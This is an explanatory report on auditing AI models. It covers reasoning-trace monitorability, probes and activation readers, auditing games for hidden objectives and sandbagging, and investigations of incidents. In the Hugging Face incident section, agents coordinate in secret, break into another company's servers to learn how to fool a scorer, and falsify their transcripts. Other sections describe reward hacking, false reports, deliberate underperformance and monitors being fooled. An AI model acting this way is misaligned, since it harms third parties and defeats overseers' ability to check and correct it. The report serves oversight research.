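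Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, but monitorability was very low in a test of whether models side with a user in a personal dispute. Among the models compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest monitorability score from its traces but a relatively high one from its actions. During OpenAI's own training runs, text in an agent's final response occasionally fooled the monitors, so seeing more text does not always help.

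The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. This improved monitorability, but less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer and not the new trace. An auditor who can question a model but can't read its traces therefore gets only part of the benefit.

OpenAI designed this study and used only its own models as monitors. These may read other OpenAI models' traces more easily than those of rivals' models. The test tasks were also partly artificial. Still, the advantage of traces over actions appeared across model families, including those of other developers.

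### When the trace omits the cause

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. An unfaithful trace can still contain enough for a monitor to catch misbehaviour, so evidence about a trace's faithfulness does not establish whether it is useful for monitoring, or vice versa.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option B, and looking at the cases where the model chooses B. If the trace never mentions the professor, it has probably omitted a cause of the answer. Young reports that in a 2025 Anthropic experiment of this kind, models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

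Young's own study has 10,506 cases in which an open-weight model followed a misleading hint. He searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to it:

| Where the hint-related words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

By this measure, a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, while one who read the traces would have missed it in about one in eight. Models differed widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's answers in 819 cases mentioned the hint, but 93% of its traces did.

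Keyword counts are crude because a trace can contain the word "pattern" or "source" without acknowledging a hint, or acknowledge a hint without using any of the keywords. Young cites his own earlier work, in which changing only the classifier shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much worse figure. Across 11 models, only 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint unprompted, but the models admitted noticing it in 99.4% of their replies to a follow-up question. This is weak evidence about raw traces, because several of the models, including GPT-5.2, do not reveal theirs. The admissions are also doubtful, because in a separate test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that had none.

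METR argue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that omissions of this kind matter less than they seem to. They first reproduced Anthropic's result, then made the clues harder. They wrote 131 clues, some as simple as a statement of the answer and others as hard as a riddle hidden in an email exchange, and attached them to maths problems that the models could not otherwise solve. For each clue, they tested whether a model could work it out without writing anything.

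METR examined 21,272 runs in which using the clue required written reasoning, and found only three where the trace plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. The traces often didn't mention easy clues. Even so, a monitor that saw the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of clue use across all runs and correctly cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions.

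The hint experiments and METR's results are compatible. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing about it, but decoding a riddle or planning a long deception without writing out the steps is harder. Traces should therefore reveal complicated misconduct more reliably than simple influences.

However, METR's detection rate may not hold in an audit. The researchers used unnatural prompts to make the models rely on the clues, which might also have made the models mention them more often. An unexplained answer to a hard maths problem is also easier to notice than an unsupported sentence in a work report. If 10 runs in 10,000 involved misconduct, a monitor with these error rates would correctly flag about 10 runs and wrongly flag about 380.

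*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges METR's position more directly. Two small models sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they were allowed to write a trace, yet the monitor still scored imperfectly on those models. A monitor can therefore miss the evidence in a trace even when the model needs that trace.

### How well monitors read

Some failures come from the monitor. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer for a set of security problems, and asked whether another model's analysis was correct. On one model's analyses, the jury matched the human label exactly in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have matched in 53%. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. Two human experts with the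 same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained usable evidence.

Auditors often have no reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight monitors to check 237 solutions to physics problems. The monitors' balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the reference answer, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.796 with it. The reference answer helped them catch errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but there was no evidence that it helped when faulty reasoning led to the right answer.

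These tasks demand technical judgement, which is harder than spotting an open statement that the model is cheating, so an auditor should test a monitor on traces with known labels before relying on its verdicts. An error in a trace isn't a sign of deceit. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school maths problems often come with invalid reasoning, even when nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to hide anything.

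### Reasoning that never becomes text

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning", as quoted in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Guan and colleagues had found no lasting decline in monitorability over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs. Their results also suggest that shorter traces are harder to monitor. If so, reasoning review will reveal less about Astra, even to OpenAI's own staff.

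A model may write less because it can do more within its layers, where all transformers do some of their work. *Think Fast* (2026) tested current models without written reasoning and found that the best could reliably follow data through five or six linked steps. As this number rises, METR's category of reasoning that has to appear in the trace shrinks.

Developers could also build models that use latent reasoning, which keeps the reasoning steps as vectors and never turns them into tokens. The wording quoted from Astra's card does not establish that Astra works this way. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studied latent reasoning in research models. Training a monitor on a translation of the hidden steps into words compensated for the missing trace in mathematics but not in general question answering. Even a willing developer of such a model would have no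 useful traces to share, so auditors would need the activations.

### What the trace could reveal about the false test report

The command log already proves that the coding agent's report was false. The raw trace may or may not show whether the falsehood was deliberate. In a similar OpenAI evaluation, the tools an agent needs are broken or missing, and the monitor has to detect whether the agent falsely claims to have finished. Guan and colleagues found real monitoring failures there, probably because a lie this simple takes no reasoning. So a trace with no sign of intent to deceive would not show that the agent had made an honest mistake.

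If the developer kept the full run and the same version of the model, the auditor could ask a follow-up question and read the new trace as well as the answer. Suppose the original trace wrongly states that the test has already run. With permission to edit the trace, the auditor could delete that sentence, have the model continue 100 times, and count how often it still reports a pass. If the false reports mostly disappeared, the statement probably caused them, but if they continued at the same rate, the agent would have made the claim without it.

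An auditor who sees only a summary might read that the agent "completed the fix and prepared its report", which is equally consistent with a lie and an honest mistake.

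## What raw traces settled in the Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, three outside investigators reported on an incident at OpenAI after studying the raw traces of the agents involved. They could not run the main model or examine its training data, so their inquiry is a good test of how far reasoning review can go without circuit tracing or influence estimation.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On 8 July some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 went on to use it as a message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,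 before the company shut them out on 13 July. At least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What the investigators received

The investigators' report is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. On 29 July they agreed terms with OpenAI for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days on site in all. They had:

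- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, all with raw traces and many of them millions of tokens long
- 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the data, at a cost they put at about $400,000

That is roughly $300 for each transcript, although some of the money went on analysing the messages.

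The extra visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could learn little about agents that used the message board for other purposes. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board. The larger set helped the investigators correct at least one basic mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in some project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

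They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did there. This check is better evidence than a developer's assurance that it has handed everything over, but an auditor needs two separate records of the same events to run it.

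### What they lacked

An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The investigators could not prompt the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to ask staff for each dataset.

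The day before the agreement, METR published its own proposal for inquiries of this kind. The investigators received only part of the access that, according to The Decoder, the proposal called for.

| Access on METR's list | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most activity on the message board |
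| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Running classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents | None |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for an even more thorough inquiry | None |

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

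OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the raw traces, compared with over 100 in the private version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the general terms of the engagement, and they state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions.

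### What the traces answered

From the raw traces, Wijk and colleagues found that stealing solutions to the benchmark was a lesser aim of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder had reported in July that this was what the agents were trying to do. Many of them had an impossible task, because nobody could exploit the program through the specified weakness. A stolen solution would not have helped them, and they were often confident that the task was impossible. They had also worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything.

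The agents did not submit the flags they already had because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting those flags.

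Hundreds of agents had the right answer but broke into another company's servers instead of submitting it. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part. An auditor who saw only the actions would have found this hard to understand. The messages explain some of it, but the traces also show how agents weighed the decision. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

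The traces also helped establish whom the agents wanted to deceive. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own runs. In the cases the investigators saw, the written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, adds that a search for attempts to deceive humans found few. His example of the most severe kind is an agent that submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

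The other answers depended less on the reasoning. The message board itself showed that the agents had worked together, handed out assignments and shared files. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of a run, so the investigators had to estimate the time of each action to put events in order. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Only OpenAI could tell them whether it had ever intended to release the research model.

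The evidence about motive is mostly what the agents wrote, and a trace can leave out or misstate the cause of an action. The agents' conduct does support the motive they stated, since they spent days on ways to fool the scorer. A direct test would be to restart runs from just before an agent joined the attack, tell the agent that no scorer would read its transcript, and count how often it still joined. The investigators could not run this test without the research model.

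### Training and the wider pattern

The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, but the investigators came across two leads. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had described agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from agents they had just encountered.

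To follow up these leads, an investigator would need the same records as for the coding agent's false test report. These are the saved rollouts with their rewards, to see whether agents that used a message board scored higher, and checkpoints from before and after May. The traces from July can't replace these records because they show only what an agent considered during a run.

The investigation also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Answering that would require transcripts from other periods, tests and models, including runs in which nobody had noticed a problem. The question was worth asking because in May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. But a list of known incidents doesn't show how common such behaviour is, and neither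 do the 1,300 transcripts, because nearly all came from one week and one benchmark.

METR had also proposed asking whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement left that question out. Investigators could answer it only by running the models in those circumstances.

### An AI reader and falsified records

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, often with one copy of the model directing many others, and checked what they could by hand. Even the model's reports on its findings came to more than a thousand pages.

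Wijk and colleagues report that Sol made mistakes they did not notice for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the report may be too charitable to the agents or make them look better organised than they were. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one.

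This matters most for the investigators' general claims about how agents reasoned, which rest on far more text than they could check, and less for individual events they traced by hand from a message to the agent that wrote it. Future investigators could have another developer's model read a random sample of the same transcripts and compare the verdicts. They could run an open-weight model on the developer's own premises to avoid sending the transcripts to a competitor.

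The second weakness is that the agents themselves had tampered with some of the transcripts. About 7%, at least 96, contained some false records of what the agent had done or the results it got back. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. But their automated search missed several cases they knew about from other evidence, and they can't rule out more careful falsification.

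Reviewers normally check what an agent writes against the log of its actions, as with the coding agent that claimed a test had passed. In this investigation the log needed checking too, and the raw traces helped. The agents did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, and one doubted that anyone was logging it. One agent noted in its reasoning that the output it had just received was not real. An auditor who relies on logs should therefore ask whether the agent could have changed them, and whether the developer kept a second copy that the agent could not access.

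### Objections to the exercise

Critics of the report objected to the short period it covered, the exclusion of root causes, the missing model and the use of Sol to study its own misconduct. Some argued that the investigators should have withdrawn and said why, because OpenAI got credit for an independent inquiry while controlling its scope and text. They also pointed out that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. One proposed remedy is a law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, as happens with air accidents.

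Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of Sol. In defence of the exercise, they point out that OpenAI let them in during its own investigation and supplied more data when they reported gaps, and they call this "an excellent precedent". METR's proposal had also allowed for narrow first inquiries, because a full inquiry could take weeks or months and the public needs some basic facts sooner.

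The complaints about scope are justified, but they concern questions the report leaves open and do not undermine the answers it gives. The complaint about independence is more serious. The authors admit that their relationship with OpenAI influenced the text, and readers cannot check how much without the transcripts, which they don't have.

### Anthropic's incidents and METR's inquiry

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their traces.

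Anthropic later withdrew this claim, at least for the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence the model saw at points in that run and restarted it from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have changed the model's actions more. Analysis of the activations also weakly suggested that some of the model's statements overstated its internal confidence.

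A monitor that read only traces would have missed this incident. When Anthropic tested such a monitor, it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Wijk and colleagues' explanation of the Hugging Face attack is better supported than Anthropic's first account, because the behavior of hundreds of agents backs it up, but it has not been tested in the same way.

Anthropic also searched its training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in reinforcement-learning transcripts but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. An investigator with every training record from OpenAI might also find no clear answer.

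Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it planned an independent review with METR, and published the terms in September. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic has given its employees permission to share confidential information. These terms are broader than OpenAI's in time and scope. Anthropic calls the access "wide-ranging", which does not specify whether METR can also run the models or search their training data.

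Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. Before the inquiry began, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that trace.

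METR's right to publish its work at Anthropic has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. In October, CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that six METR staff could now publish assessments, including those of incidents, without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact limited categories such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

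METR does not appear to have published any findings from its inquiry into the hacking incidents. Its 5 November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

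## How much deeper access changes what auditors find

The Hugging Face investigators could not tell what they would have found with the research model or its training data, and no second team with better access examined the same incident. Researchers can compare levels of access in experiments called auditing games. They give a model a secret behaviour, hand the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and vary what else the auditors receive.

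### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek whatever earns a high score from its grader, which researchers call reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model through an API.

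The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which one made the difference. With only four teams, skill or luck may also have played a part.

A later experiment on the same model helps separate the two. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the investigation to automated agents. Agents with a tool that translates activations into sentences found the root cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents without it. Unlike agents in earlier work, they could also succeed without the training data. For this model, access to the internals can be enough if the auditor has a good tool for reading them. Testing agents with the training data but without the internals would show how much auditors can find from the data alone.

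### Planted behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of target models so that software could run thousands of audits. They made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. One copy flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code.

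The researchers made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in two ways and hiding it in two ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by showing it evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

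The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
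|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Special prompting techniques, used by the agent alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques let the auditor force the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues classify all three as black-box, but a chat window doesn't offer them, so an auditor of a closed model would have to ask the developer for an interface that does.

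The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the tools made almost no difference to the rate. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

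More access made some results worse because it misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. For the model that cheats on programming problems, for example, one tool found internal features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

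The tools helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 when it could see the model's features, and in 14 when it could question a second model trained to describe activations. But it identified the behaviour in 15 runs with a helper that wrote varied prompts and had no access to the internals.

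These figures depend on Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator as well as the value of each tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. They also warn that a behaviour introduced by brief fine-tuning may be easier to find in the activations than one that developed over a whole training run. The agent never received the training data, so the benchmark can't answer the question that the hidden-objective game left open.

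### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging, where a model conceals its abilities. A red team prepared five models. Two performed far below their ability on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

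The blue team had the weights from the start, but in the first phase the rules barred it from training the models or computing gradients. It spent up to 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes on the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the only model it declared fit for release was sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and it classified two correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. This exposed the model the team had wanted to release, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. For the other sandbagging model, confidence fell from 93% to 49%. The team did not have time to train that model on the one task where it underperformed, and later analysis suggested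 that doing so would have caught it.

Permission to train the models therefore helped more than reading their activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to a harmless model's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues note that fine-tuning also raised the scores of some harmless models, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was hiding anything. The study is a useful warning, but it covered only five models and one team, too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

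### What a single layer of activations adds

The result of an auditing game reflects the whole investigation, so it is hard to tell how much each input contributed. Goyal and colleagues measured the inputs separately, using probes of different sizes as the auditors.

To build a probe for lies, an auditor runs the model on examples already known to be lies or honest replies, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The largest probes for this task had about 30,000 parameters per block, compared with billions in a transcoder. Training a probe doesn't require gradients from the model under audit. But the auditor learns only that a property is probably present, not how the model computed its answer.

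The researchers tested four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model whether simple statements were true, sometimes instructing it to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

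| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, that one layer added 0.13, and each layer further in added 0.01 or less. Using 100 transcripts with the layer gave slightly better results than using 3,000 without it. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

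The extra disclosure was only 256 numbers per reply, which the researchers produced by averaging the layer's activations over all the tokens and compressing the result. A developer could share these numbers without giving away the weights, and most of the benefit in this test would remain. But the benefit varied between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, which was also the one where deeper layers kept helping. A rule based on Gemma would give an auditor of the Mistral model too little access.

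Unfamiliar lies were much harder to catch. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When a model chose a wrong answer under pressure, without an instruction to deceive, probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made this slightly worse, and more layers sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise signs of the instruction to lie. Nobody told the coding agent to claim that its test had passed, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would do on the agent's report.

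Deeper access helped much less in fairness audits, where the auditor estimates how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people. On 1,650 small classifiers, more access reduced the error in this estimate by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the auditor is averaging outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

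Access mattered most for detecting a developer that receives one question but returns the model's answer to a different one, chosen to look plausible. This could undermine any audit in which the developer runs the queries. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no predictions can't detect it, and the probes scored 0.50 however many queries they had. The raw output score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains the most information about which question the model actually received.

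The researchers tested probes, not circuits, and did not vary access to the weights or the training corpus, so their results can't show how useful circuit tracing or influence estimation would be. They do show that a demand for "white-box access" is too imprecise, since access to a single layer was nearly enough for one task and almost useless for another.

### Suspicions the model did not write down

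Removing or adding written thoughts about being tested in o3's reasoning traces changed its behaviour, but some models suspect a test without writing about it. Anthropic used an activation reader to look for these cases before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

The reader is half of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a natural language autoencoder. It is a copy of the model that receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, so the text has to carry information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

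| Method | To build it | To use it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for labelled examples | Activations from the run |
| Activation reader | The model's weights, a large text sample and substantial computing time | Activations from the run and the trained reader |
| Steering | Activations for pairs of contrasting prompts | Permission to alter activations during a run |

Readers are much easier to use than attribution graphs because their output is ordinary text, but that text includes invented details. A reader shown a passage about Korean history may name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They use readers to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods.

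One of their cases resembles the coding agent's false report. Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool disagreed. The reader's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs supported the account of the calculation.

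Anthropic used another program to put Mythos Preview through simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. It removed conversations that openly mentioned testing, then applied the reader at the point just before each of the model's replies. It found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In one conversation, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the reader's output described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

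The system card states that most of this awareness was unspoken and gives the exact split in a chart. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page of notes on the card, transcribes it:

| Where the awareness appeared | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research cite the same 6.5% and 0.8%. The 0.8% counts turns that showed awareness of being tested only in the text. Another 0.3% showed it in both places, which brings the total to the card's 7.6%. So the model wrote about being tested in 1.1% of turns, and someone who read only the text would have noticed about one in seven of the turns with clear signs.

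The chart also shows that the reader missed most of the cases in which the model put its suspicion in writing. These made up 1.1% of all cases, and the ones the reader detected made up only 0.3%, perhaps because the model became suspicious only after the point where the reader was applied. The true rate of unspoken awareness may therefore be higher than 6.5%.

It could also be lower, since nobody can directly observe what a model believes. As a control, Anthropic ran the reader on about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions, and it flagged seven (roughly 0.3%). This suggests most of the 6.5% is not noise, although Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the reader. In tests on Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more awareness in evaluations than in real use,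 and less when they made the evaluations more realistic, as expected from a working detector.

Anthropic then steered an early version of the model away from the internal patterns associated with being tested. The model cooperated with misuse more often, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, its overall rate of bad behaviour stayed below that of unsteered Opus 4.6. Unspoken awareness of being tested therefore made this model look somewhat better than it was, but the experiment did not uncover a dangerous hidden personality.

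No outside evaluator appears to have repeated either measurement. That would require the model's activations, a reader trained from its weights, and a way to steer it. Apollo Research argue that developers should give evaluators the activations by default where they suspect such awareness, and let evaluators steer the model wherever the developers did so themselves. Researchers can already test the method on open-weight models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained readers, but those tests can't confirm a figure for Mythos Preview.

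If the developer conceded less, the evaluator could still partly check the published rate by supplying an unlabeled mix of realistic and obviously artificial conversations and having the developer run the reader on all of them. If the reported awareness were no higher for the artificial ones, the evaluator would have reason to doubt the published rate.

### An audit that did not need the weights

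Some evidence points the other way. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit small networks that predict whether a patient will die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the researchers knew what each network should have learned. They planted a relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rises only above a certain laboratory value, and none in others.

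Astra could run calculations in Python. In some runs it could use the network's weights, and in the others it could only submit made-up patients and see the network's predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, 27 with the weights and 12 without. The runs without the weights were just as accurate, even on the largest network, which had 38,401 weights.

The researchers also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three attempts with access to the network's weights and in all three without it. On a network trained on unbiased records, Astra raised one false alarm, in a run with access to the weights.

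Access to the weights was of little use without computational tools. When Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools, it did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered rather than access to the weights, so a hospital could audit such a product without asking the vendor to disclose the model.

This conclusion is reasonable for small medical calculators, but it doesn't apply to large language models. The networks had at most 20 inputs, and risk changed smoothly with each of them, so an auditor could cover the range of inputs with systematic queries. A language model with 70 billion parameters has nearly two million times as many weights as the largest of these networks, and nobody can test it on every text it might receive. The clinical networks also could not recognise an audit and behave differently during it. Liu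 and Yang caution that their results may not hold for models trained on real patients or for problems of an unknown form.

Their result agrees with the fairness experiment and, to some extent, with the 56 planted behaviours. When the answer is visible in the outputs, an auditor learns more from many well-chosen queries than from examining the model's internals.

### Which questions justify which inputs

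| Audit question | Inputs the experiments support |
|---|---|
| Do the model's outputs differ between groups of people? | Many queries and enough computing power |
| Does the model have an unknown bad habit? | Many varied prompts and control over their format, with activations as a supplement |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to fine-tune it, and time to try every important task |
| Did the developer return the model's real answers? | Activations, including those nearest the input |
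| Is this reply a lie? | One layer of activations, with labelled lies of a similar kind |
| Does the model suspect a test without writing so? | Activations, a trained reader and permission to steer |
| Which training data caused the behaviour? | The training data, though no experiment here isolates their value |

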